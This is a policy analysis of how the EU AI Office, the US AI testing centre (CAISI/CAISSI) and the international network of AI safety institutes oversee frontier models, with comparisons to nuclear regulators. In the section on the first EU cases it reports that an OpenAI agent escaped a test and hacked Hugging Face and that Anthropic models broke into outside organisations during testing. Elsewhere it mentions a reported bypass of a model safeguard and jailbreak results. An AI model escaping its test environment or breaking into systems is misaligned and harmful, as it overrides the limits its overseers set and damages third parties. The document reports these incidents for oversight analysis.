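Data protection authorities can question a foreign company about how its chatbot handles personal data. The European Union's AI Act covers dangerous abilities in the model itself, such as hacking. The EU AI Office enforces these rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Most of the leading general-purpose models come from the United States or China.

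Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from developers, fine them and test their models. This gives it more power over the models themselves than Italy's Garante had over ChatGPT. But it is less formally independent, because it is part of the European Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade deals and promotes its AI industry.

### Which developers the Act covers

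The rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces the definition of placing a model on the market, which is making it available there for the first time. An American company that sells access to a hosted model in Germany has to comply, and so does a Chinese company that publishes weights for Germans to download.

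Companies based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The Office can send questions to the representative. A representative that believes the company is breaking the Act must resign and tell the Office why. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that labs with a US address are still within the EU regulator's reach.

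The representative gives the Office someone to write to, which the Garante lacked when DeepSeek's owners replied that European law did not apply to them. But a representative need not hold any of the company's money or computers. Developers of freely licensed open-weight models don't need a representative unless the model is considered to pose a systemic risk.

The Act's strictest duties apply only to models with systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will.

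Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is a rough guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. DeepSeek's R1, for example, probably took less computing than the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold, or designate a model that falls below it because of the model's abilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate.

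### What developers must do

All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains. These risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

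Developers do most of this work themselves, much as nuclear operators are mainly responsible for their plants' safety. The Act does not require the Office to approve a model before release.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, though the Office could not enforce them for the first year. Developers of models that were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duties, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among those that have signed it. Meta has not. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

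### The Office's powers

The Act sets out the Office's powers over models as a series of steps, each more intrusive than the last.

| Step | What the Office or the Commission can do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers from the developer | Must state the legal basis and purpose |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if needed | Must consult a board of member states first; allowed if the documents were not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
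| Measures (Article 93) | Ask the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Must be necessary and appropriate; orders to reduce a risk need an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it |

The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it asks for access or measures. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the case, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. The Commission could fine the developer for breaking that promise. Canada's privacy commissioner, by contrast, had to accept promises from X and xAI that he could not enforce.

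Unlike Ofcom and the Garante in the chatbot cases, the Office can have experts examine the model itself, and a developer that refuses them access risks a fine. The experts still depend on the developer for that access, so they would have to trust that the version they tested was the one in use.

Withdrawal is harder to enforce. The Act lets the Commission "request" that a developer withdraw a model and fine the developer for refusing, but the rules on models do not let the Office block a model by itself. Christoph estimates that a 3% fine could exceed €9 billion for a company the size of Alphabet, Google's parent. A developer with few European assets and little interest in European customers would have less to fear, and a recall could not remove copies of an open-weight model that had already been downloaded.

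### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act three weeks before the Office's powers began. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, but did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

The amendment also made the Office solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. A system is the finished product, such as ChatGPT, not the model inside it. The Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that lack reasonable safeguards and predictably produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

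When the Office inspects the companies behind these systems, its officials may enter their premises, copy records and question staff, with police help if necessary. The premises must be "located in the Union", so officials investigating ChatGPT could search OpenAI's Irish office but not its San Francisco headquarters, where they would probably find more of what they needed. The amendment did not extend these inspections to the separate rules on models, so a case about whether OpenAI had tested a model properly would still depend on documents and remote access.

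### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. It contains no matching clause for the EU's AI Office, which is hardly a separate body in law. According to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission.

The Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, which also tries to build up Europe's AI industry. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it said the Office's new lead scientific adviser would work on the "innovation and adoption" of models as well as testing them. Fortune (2026) described the Office's new enforcement team as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition.

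Japan's former nuclear regulator, NISA, was in much the same position inside the economy ministry. If AI had a standard like the IAEA's on keeping regulators separate from promoters, the Office would probably not meet it.

But the likely conflict of interest differs from Japan's. NISA regulated Japanese power companies that its parent ministry wanted to succeed. The AI Office mostly regulates American and Chinese developers, and the Commission has no obvious wish to protect them. It might instead be too easy on a European company such as Mistral, or drop a case against an American one to get a better trade deal. Foreign developers could also suspect the Office of being strict with them to help their European rivals.

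The Commission can defend the arrangement. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, so a French minister cannot lawfully tell the Office to spare a French company. The Commission has also enforced competition law for decades while conducting trade policy, and has fined many large foreign companies. A small independent agency might find it harder to resist pressure from Washington.

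In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a competition fine on Google while the EU waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the fine, of €2.95 billion, a few days later. Trade policy seems to have delayed the fine but did not stop it. Trade pressure might more easily deter an official from opening a weaker case.

The Office also has too few staff for its task. Before it gained its new powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank that Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The July amendment requires the EU to give the Office adequate resources but does not set a staffing level, and the Commission decides how many of its own staff to assign.

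### Who checks the Office

The Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the Office and national authorities. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. At least 80% of members must come from the EU or a few closely associated countries such as Norway, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members serve in a personal capacity and must publicly declare their interests.

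The panel's main power is to send the Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU. An alert can lead to an evaluation of the model, though the Office may decide not to act. The panel can also ask for information, and the Office can appoint panel members to test models. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

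An alert from the panel could embarrass an Office that had ignored a dangerous model, especially if the alert became public. But the panel's job is to judge models and advise on enforcement, not to check whether the Office has enough competent staff or whether a commissioner has pressured it. The Commission also chooses the panel's members and decides whether to reappoint them.

Other EU bodies can examine parts of the Office's work. The Court of Justice reviews its decisions when someone sues, and this will usually be a company that thinks the Office was too strict. Outsiders who think it has done too little will find it much harder to sue. The European Court of Auditors can audit its spending, the European Ombudsman can investigate complaints of bad administration, and the European Parliament can question the commissioner in charge.

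None of them regularly examines whether the Office is competent and free of improper influence. The Act requires the Commission to evaluate the Office's work and powers by August 2028. Because the Office is part of the Commission, this will be a self-assessment, like the IAEA's review of its own safety rules after Fukushima.

The AI Act makes the Commission the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models. No other regulator can overrule the AI Office if it is too lenient with a model, and no national authority can enforce the rules if the Commission decides not to act. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the other authorities overruled Ireland's regulator in the WhatsApp case. Christoph sees an advantage in having a single enforcer, because it avoids the uneven enforcement that 27 data protection authorities have produced.

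### Access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. European officials wanted to know what it could do to European computer systems. The AI Office could not yet compel anyone to show it a model, so they had to negotiate over the next five months.

OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that spring. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In June Anthropic agreed to share Mythos, The Next Web reports.

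Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 to approved partners, along with a related model, Fable 5, when a US government order limited the models to Americans. By 13 June, Anthropic had halted access to both, as Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported. The Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic received clearance to restore Mythos 5 to certain organisations in the United States.

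On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was three months after approved partners first received the model and five months after Anthropic announced the preview. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

Although ENISA has expertise in hacking, it does not enforce the AI Act, so it can warn the Commission about what it finds but cannot order Anthropic to fix anything. There is no public sign that any EU body tested the April preview.

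Anthropic decided whether to share Mythos, though for part of June it needed the US government's permission. The EU's new powers may have encouraged it to share the model, since it knew the Office could soon demand access. Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the Commission has not said it used Article 92. The US order may explain some of the delay, but neither side has said so.

### Did the Act apply to Mythos?

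The Act can cover a model that has not been generally released. If Anthropic supplied the preview to even one organisation for use in the EU, it probably placed the model on the EU market and had to meet the duties on testing, incidents and security. The Office could not have enforced those duties in April, but it could now enforce them for such a model.

If Anthropic gave the model only to organisations outside Europe, the AI Act's duties probably did not apply. A developer can therefore avoid the AI Office's oversight by keeping a model out of Europe, and may well do so with its most dangerous models. Europeans would still bear some of the risk, because someone in another country could use such a model to attack a European hospital or power company.

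The law is less clear about models that developers use only internally. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the law can cover internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The law would probably cover a hidden model that checks European customers' requests, but it might not cover one that only helps the developer's researchers, even if that were the company's most capable model.

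The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer is still using for "research, development or prototyping" before placing them on the market, so the Commission does not have to supervise every laboratory experiment. Events in the summer of 2026 showed that an unfinished model can do more than a little harm outside the laboratory, which the drafters may not have expected.

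### The first cases

In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. The Commission was already talking to both companies when its powers took effect, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

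The Commission's first regulatory move under the Act was to request information from AI companies, and by 26 August it had sent requests to more than 30 of them in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Starting with so many companies looks like routine supervision, which Christoph had recommended in May as a way to find gaps early. The breadth of the requests also made it harder for Washington to say that the EU was singling out American firms.

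OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about the hacks, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Office wants to know, for instance, whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape.

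Lawyers quoted on the case say that the Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Office's authority. Their argument is reasonable if the models were prototypes that nobody outside the companies had used, but weaker if the companies were testing a model they already sold or a close version of one. The Act's other research exemption covers only models made solely for scientific research, and a product under development hardly fits that description.

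The Office may be able to get answers without winning this argument. Both companies sell models in the EU that carry systemic risk, so they have to evaluate those models and keep them secure. The Office can ask how they do this, and the answers would probably cover the same test environments that failed in July. It would need the stronger legal claim to fine a company for the hacks themselves.

The Office is not known to have ordered an evaluation or fined anyone under the rules on models. That is not surprising after four months, since the Commission fined no one in the first year of its comparable powers over large online platforms. But developers release new models every few months, so a two-year case may end in a decision about a model that few people still use.

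### Pressure from Washington

The US government has objected to the EU's digital rules in general, not only the AI Act. In November 2025 its commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to softer digital rules. The next month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the rules for online platforms, from entering the country. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under its rules on digital competition, President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reports.

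The Commission imposed that fine despite the earlier threats, and a month later it sent its requests to the AI companies. So far the pressure has not visibly stopped it from using the AI Act. The July amendment did delay other parts of the Act, as American companies had wanted, but the EU attributed the delay to late technical standards, and many European companies had also asked for more time.

Trade pressure may matter more when the Commission has to choose between requesting documents, which is a small burden for an American company, and ordering the company to withdraw its main product. The same commissioners would have to weigh a risk from one model against tariffs on cars or wine. If they accepted a weak promise from the developer instead, outsiders would struggle to tell whether their reasons were technical or commercial.

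### Can a large market set rules for the world?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the EU's influence over companies elsewhere the "Brussels effect". A company that wants to sell to the EU's 450 million people must follow its rules. If making two versions of the product costs more than making one, the company will apply the strict rules everywhere, and customers in other countries will benefit even if their governments do nothing.

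Some of the AI Act's duties fit this argument well. A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and usually sells much the same model worldwide. If European rules lead it to test the model more thoroughly for hacking ability, or guard its weights better against theft, people outside Europe are safer too. Protecting only the European copy of the weights would be of little use, because a thief could get the same model by stealing the American copy.

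The effect is weaker where a company can easily treat countries differently. OpenAI gave people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data, and X blocked some of Grok's images only in places where they were illegal. A company can also release a model in Europe months later than elsewhere, or not at all. Its home government can also cut off access however attractive the European market is, as the United States did in June when its order cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models.

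Small states outside the EU get the least from this arrangement. A country of five million people cannot credibly threaten a developer with the loss of its market, and if it copied the AI Act, some developers might leave. It can hope to benefit from Europe's rules, but it has no vote on them and no right to the incident reports and documents that developers give the Office, most of which are confidential. If a model were especially dangerous in the country's language or to its power grid, the Office would have no duty to investigate.

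Small EU members benefit from sharing the power of the whole market. Acting alone, Estonia or Malta could never make Anthropic hand over source code, but the Commission can do it for them. But they depend on the Commission to act. A national authority that suspects a fault in a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will and, if not, why.

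The Office's value to countries outside the EU depends largely on what it publishes. Christoph argues that regulators elsewhere could build on its work if it produced safety information they could apply in their own countries. A small state could then learn what was wrong with a model its people were using, but it would still need someone with power over the developer to get the problem fixed.

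## The United States AI testing centre and the White House

Most leading AI developers are American, so a US government office is best placed to examine their models before release. The office is part of the US Commerce Department and cannot make rules, fine developers or block models. It has had three names since 2023: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). People in most countries use models that the centre may test, but their governments have no say in how it works.

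### Three names

The Commerce Department created the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Joe Biden's direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. It placed the institute inside its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's job was to define the risks of AI and give guidance on reducing them, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). Developers shared information with it voluntarily. The institute also set up a taskforce on national security testing with experts from several departments and the National Security Agency (NSA), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

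President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as help with hacking or with biological and chemical weapons. It would also compare American models with those of adversaries and check the adversaries' models for backdoors.

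Most of this continued the institute's work, but under the statement the centre also had to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This duty could conflict with its testing. If its testers found an American model dangerous, the European Commission could use the finding to justify restrictions on that model, which the centre was supposed to resist if they were burdensome and unnecessary.

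The centre's latest name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, as the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains. The tasks listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are worded almost exactly as they were in 2025, including the one about foreign regulation.

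Neither version of the mandate requires the centre to publish its findings. However, the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed it to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, quotes that instruction in a letter to Lutnick.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to anonymous Washington Post sources quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). They said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the administration had declared it a supply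 chain risk.

Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked someone else. A department spokesman said on the record only that the department had selected Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The two accounts differ on who made the decision, but in both the centre lost its intended head within days.

Fall resigned in July, three months after his appointment. The department confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026), and an unnamed official said the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not named one by early November.

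### The voluntary testing framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides. If the model qualifies, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the government would review only models that were a real step up in hacking ability,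 according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

The order put the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security in charge, and required them to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. It did not mention CAISI, although the centre already had testing agreements with developers. The order covered only hacking, while the centre's mandate also includes biological and chemical weapons.

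An unnamed White House official said in early August that the agencies had finished the framework by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Outsiders still know little about the framework beyond what is in the order. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about it and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House cyber office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

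### The halt in publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story. The Journal's unnamed sources said Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, and they expected the centre to keep testing models for use inside government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the same work the centre was already doing.

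The White House did not confirm or deny the instruction. Its spokeswoman said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

If there was an instruction, the centre did not stop publishing at once. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a review of an open-weight Chinese model. Later that month it published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

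The centre may also have narrowed what it published. Khanna cites reports that it had dropped findings on censorship from recent reviews of Chinese models. NIST's summary of the GLM-5.2 review covers the model's abilities and safeguards but lists no finding on censorship, which fits those reports. Khanna also cites reports that the centre had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

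The national security case for secrecy is strongest before release. If the centre publicly reported that an unreleased model was unusually good at breaking into computers, foreign spies would know which company's weights to steal. The case is weaker once anyone can try the model. The government published the GLM-5.2 review even though the review found that the model would help people write software for cyberattacks. The centre could also publish its main conclusions and keep the dangerous details secret, much as Japan's nuclear regulator withholds security and commercial secrets from its public records.

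Ted Budd (2026), a senator from Trump's own Republican Party, also criticised the halt. On 26 June he asked the White House to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible. He supported the NSA's role, but argued that published findings helped other researchers and helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Both reviews he listed were of DeepSeek models.

### Closer to the White House

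In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a story in The Information summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. A senior Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, the month Burns left, and before the reported order to stop publishing.

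The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former government officials told it that people at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The former officials did not want to be named because they feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

| 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
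|---|---|---|
| April: change of director | The Commerce Department selected Fall | The White House forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic |
| June: halt in publication | A general statement about many agencies contributing | Cairncross and others told the centre to pause its public reviews |
| July: Fall's resignation | The department confirmed it and named an acting head | The department had always meant his appointment to be temporary |
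| August: voluntary framework | The executive order that called for it | Agencies finished it on time |
| October: move to the White House | No comment from the White House or the department | Three senior officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross |
| November: informal reporting | No answer to specific questions | A White House office asked people at the centre to report to it |

The last two accounts differ in detail, but they are more credible together than either would be alone. The first relied on serving officials who defended the change and the second on former officials who had reason to worry about it, yet both groups said that people at the centre were to answer to the White House. No published order sets out the arrangement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the White House may change a test result or only wants to hear it sooner.

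The administration's stated reason for the move is coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems in working with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. This is plausible, because the order of 2 June involved at least half a dozen agencies, and a small office inside NIST could easily be left out. Testers who take part in the discussions may also stop officials from overreacting to a minor flaw.

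Supporters of the change also argue that being close to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press reported that the centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI has called for more funding and support for the centre, but a developer may prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator with binding powers.

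Critics fear that the administration could politicise technical judgements, and that the centre might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but changes would be hard to detect because the reviews are unpublished.

### How the centre compares with a nuclear regulator

The centre would do badly by the standards that foreign reviewers apply to nuclear regulators, starting with the separation of regulation from promotion. Its mandate is to test American models, but also to promote American standards and oppose burdensome foreign rules. Japan's former nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, but the law required the minister to put safety first, whereas the centre's mandate does not rank safety above its other aims.

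These duties could make the centre lenient with American models and harsh with Chinese ones. But its review of GLM-5.2 does not look like propaganda. The centre called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and said it might resist some attacks better than other Chinese models. The centre's fairness to American developers is harder to judge because the public has few recent reviews of their models to check.

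The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to give their regulators adequate money and staff. The US nuclear regulator has a far larger budget than the AI testing centre, but it has to license and inspect reactors all over the country. Britain's AI institute is a fairer comparison because, like the US centre, it tests models without regulating anyone. The US centre's budget is one-eighth the size of the institute's, which is hard to call adequate for the country where most of the leading developers work.

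The centre's clearest weakness is how its directors are appointed. Japan's parliament must approve the members of its nuclear regulator, but the Commerce Department picked both of the centre's directors in 2026 without legislative approval, and nothing protected Burns from losing the job in his first week. The centre's legal position is also fragile. Lutnick rewrote its mandate in 2025 by announcement, much as India's government could have rewritten the role of its nuclear board before the 2025 act.

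Japan's nuclear regulator also makes its decisions in public meetings, while the centre has no duty under its mandate to publish anything.

Independence matters at least as much for the centre as for a regulator, because the centre's only product is its findings. Defenders could reply that these standards are for regulators, and that the centre, which cannot order a developer to do anything, could not license an unsafe model even if it were captured. But courts and journalists can examine a regulator's licences and orders, while a test report suppressed by the White House may leave no public record.

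### What other governments lost

Foreign governments never had a right to the centre's findings, but they could read whatever it published. In late 2024 the American and British institutes released joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. A government with no testers of its own could learn about a model's capabilities from such a report without asking the developer.

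The GLM-5.2 review found that the model's general abilities were similar to those of an American model from six months earlier, and that its hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The model also blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. An official in a small country could use these findings when deciding whether hospitals or ministries should install the model.

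Governments can still draw on developers' own safety reports, the work of Britain's institute, and the EU AI Office, which can now demand documents and test models itself. But developers have an interest in looking safe, and most of what the EU AI Office collects is confidential. The new American testing is unlikely to fill the gap. The June order lets agencies share their classified assessments with AI developers and researchers but does not mention foreign governments. Close allies may receive some through intelligence channels, but most other countries probably will not.

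The drawbacks of this secrecy became clear on 12 June, when Lutnick issued the order that cut foreigners off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government believed there was a way round a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days of private negotiations.

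Foreign governments whose citizens had lost access to the models could not tell which side was right, because the department had not disclosed its evidence. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democratic senators warned that allies might stop relying on American models if Washington could withdraw them without notice. The senators also asked which agencies make such decisions and what role the centre plays, so even members of Congress did not know whether the centre's testers had been involved.

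American critics had several ways to press for answers, but none was very effective. Budd, Khanna and the five senators wrote letters, and the Protect Democracy Project went to court. In October Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally answered any of her oversight requests in nearly two years, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Her complaint covered the whole department, not the centre in particular, and she belonged to the minority party, which cannot normally issue subpoenas.

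Foreign governments had none of these options. When Trump dismissed a nuclear commissioner, the other members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety could send the United States written questions about it and expect a reply. No treaty gives them the same right to question the United States about the AI centre. They could raise the halt in publication through diplomats, but the United States had no obligation to explain it or even confirm that it had happened.

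## The network of AI safety institutes compared with nuclear peer review

The American testing centre is one of ten government offices in an international network that works on how to test AI models. Since 2024 these offices have run tests together, compared their code and published their disagreements. The network is an obvious place to look for the beginnings of peer review, but so far its members have examined only models and testing methods and have not reviewed one another.

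### Ten members and one enforcer

Offices from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as "technical organisations" and listed four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and involving countries at every level of development. The members planned to share test results "as appropriate", but not to review one another's competence or independence.

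China is not a member of the network, although many leading developers are Chinese. Members can test Chinese models whose weights are public, but no Chinese office helps decide how they are tested. India is not a member either, although members have tested models in Hindi and Telugu.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes this as a "re-focus" on the science of testing and says that Britain became the network's coordinator. The American centre hosted the meeting. Two months later the centre, then called CAISI, said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (CAISI, 2026). Governments promote their own interests in most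 international bodies, but a peer reviewer is supposed to apply the same standard to every country, including allies.

The EU AI Office is the only member that enforces binding rules on general-purpose models. The American, British, Canadian and Australian members are units of ministries responsible for business or technology. Japan's institute works inside a government IT agency under METI, the ministry that once housed the nuclear regulator NISA. South Korea's is part of a state-funded research institute, and Singapore's grew out of a university research centre. France's is a partnership of existing public bodies, with no legal identity of its own.

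Britain's AI Security Institute is a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the use of AI. Ministers created the institute in 2023 without an act of Parliament. In February 2025 they renamed it and removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus, again without needing a vote. They could presumably change it the same way in future.

When the ministry's press office announced the network's new name, it called public trust vital to AI adoption. An institute that found a popular model unsafe might damage that trust. Nothing suggests that ministers have pressed the institute to soften a finding, but no outside body regularly checks whether they have.

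### Do institutes get the same result from the same test?

Network members have published three joint exercises. In June 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes also published a test the two had run together.

| | Pilot, late 2024 | Language tests, early 2025 | Agent tests, mid-2025 | Singapore and South Korea, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Three |
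| Tasks | School maths, reading and general knowledge | Over 6,000 translated prompts on crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick the model | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 hacking tasks | 12 office, customer service and personal tasks |
| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9 for fraud and data leaks | Not compared |
| Who ran the models | The US, the UK and Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office for hacking | Both institutes, separately |

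In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama model the same school maths problems. Singapore measured the model's accuracy at 89.9%, more than six points below the American figure. The three teams shared their code and logs, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They found that their programs differed in how they extracted the answer from the model's text and in how much text they let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK.

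The same institutes' scores on a reading test were 73.3 for the UK, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the US, though none of them had made a mistake. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had refined its instructions, while the other two used basic ones. Careful instructions reveal more of what a model can do, but basic ones may be closer to what an ordinary user gets. An institute therefore has to decide which of these it wants to measure before anyone can judge whether its score is right.

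Maths answers are easy to mark, but in the language tests the institutes had to judge whether a model's answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The models did worst on jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get round the model's rules.

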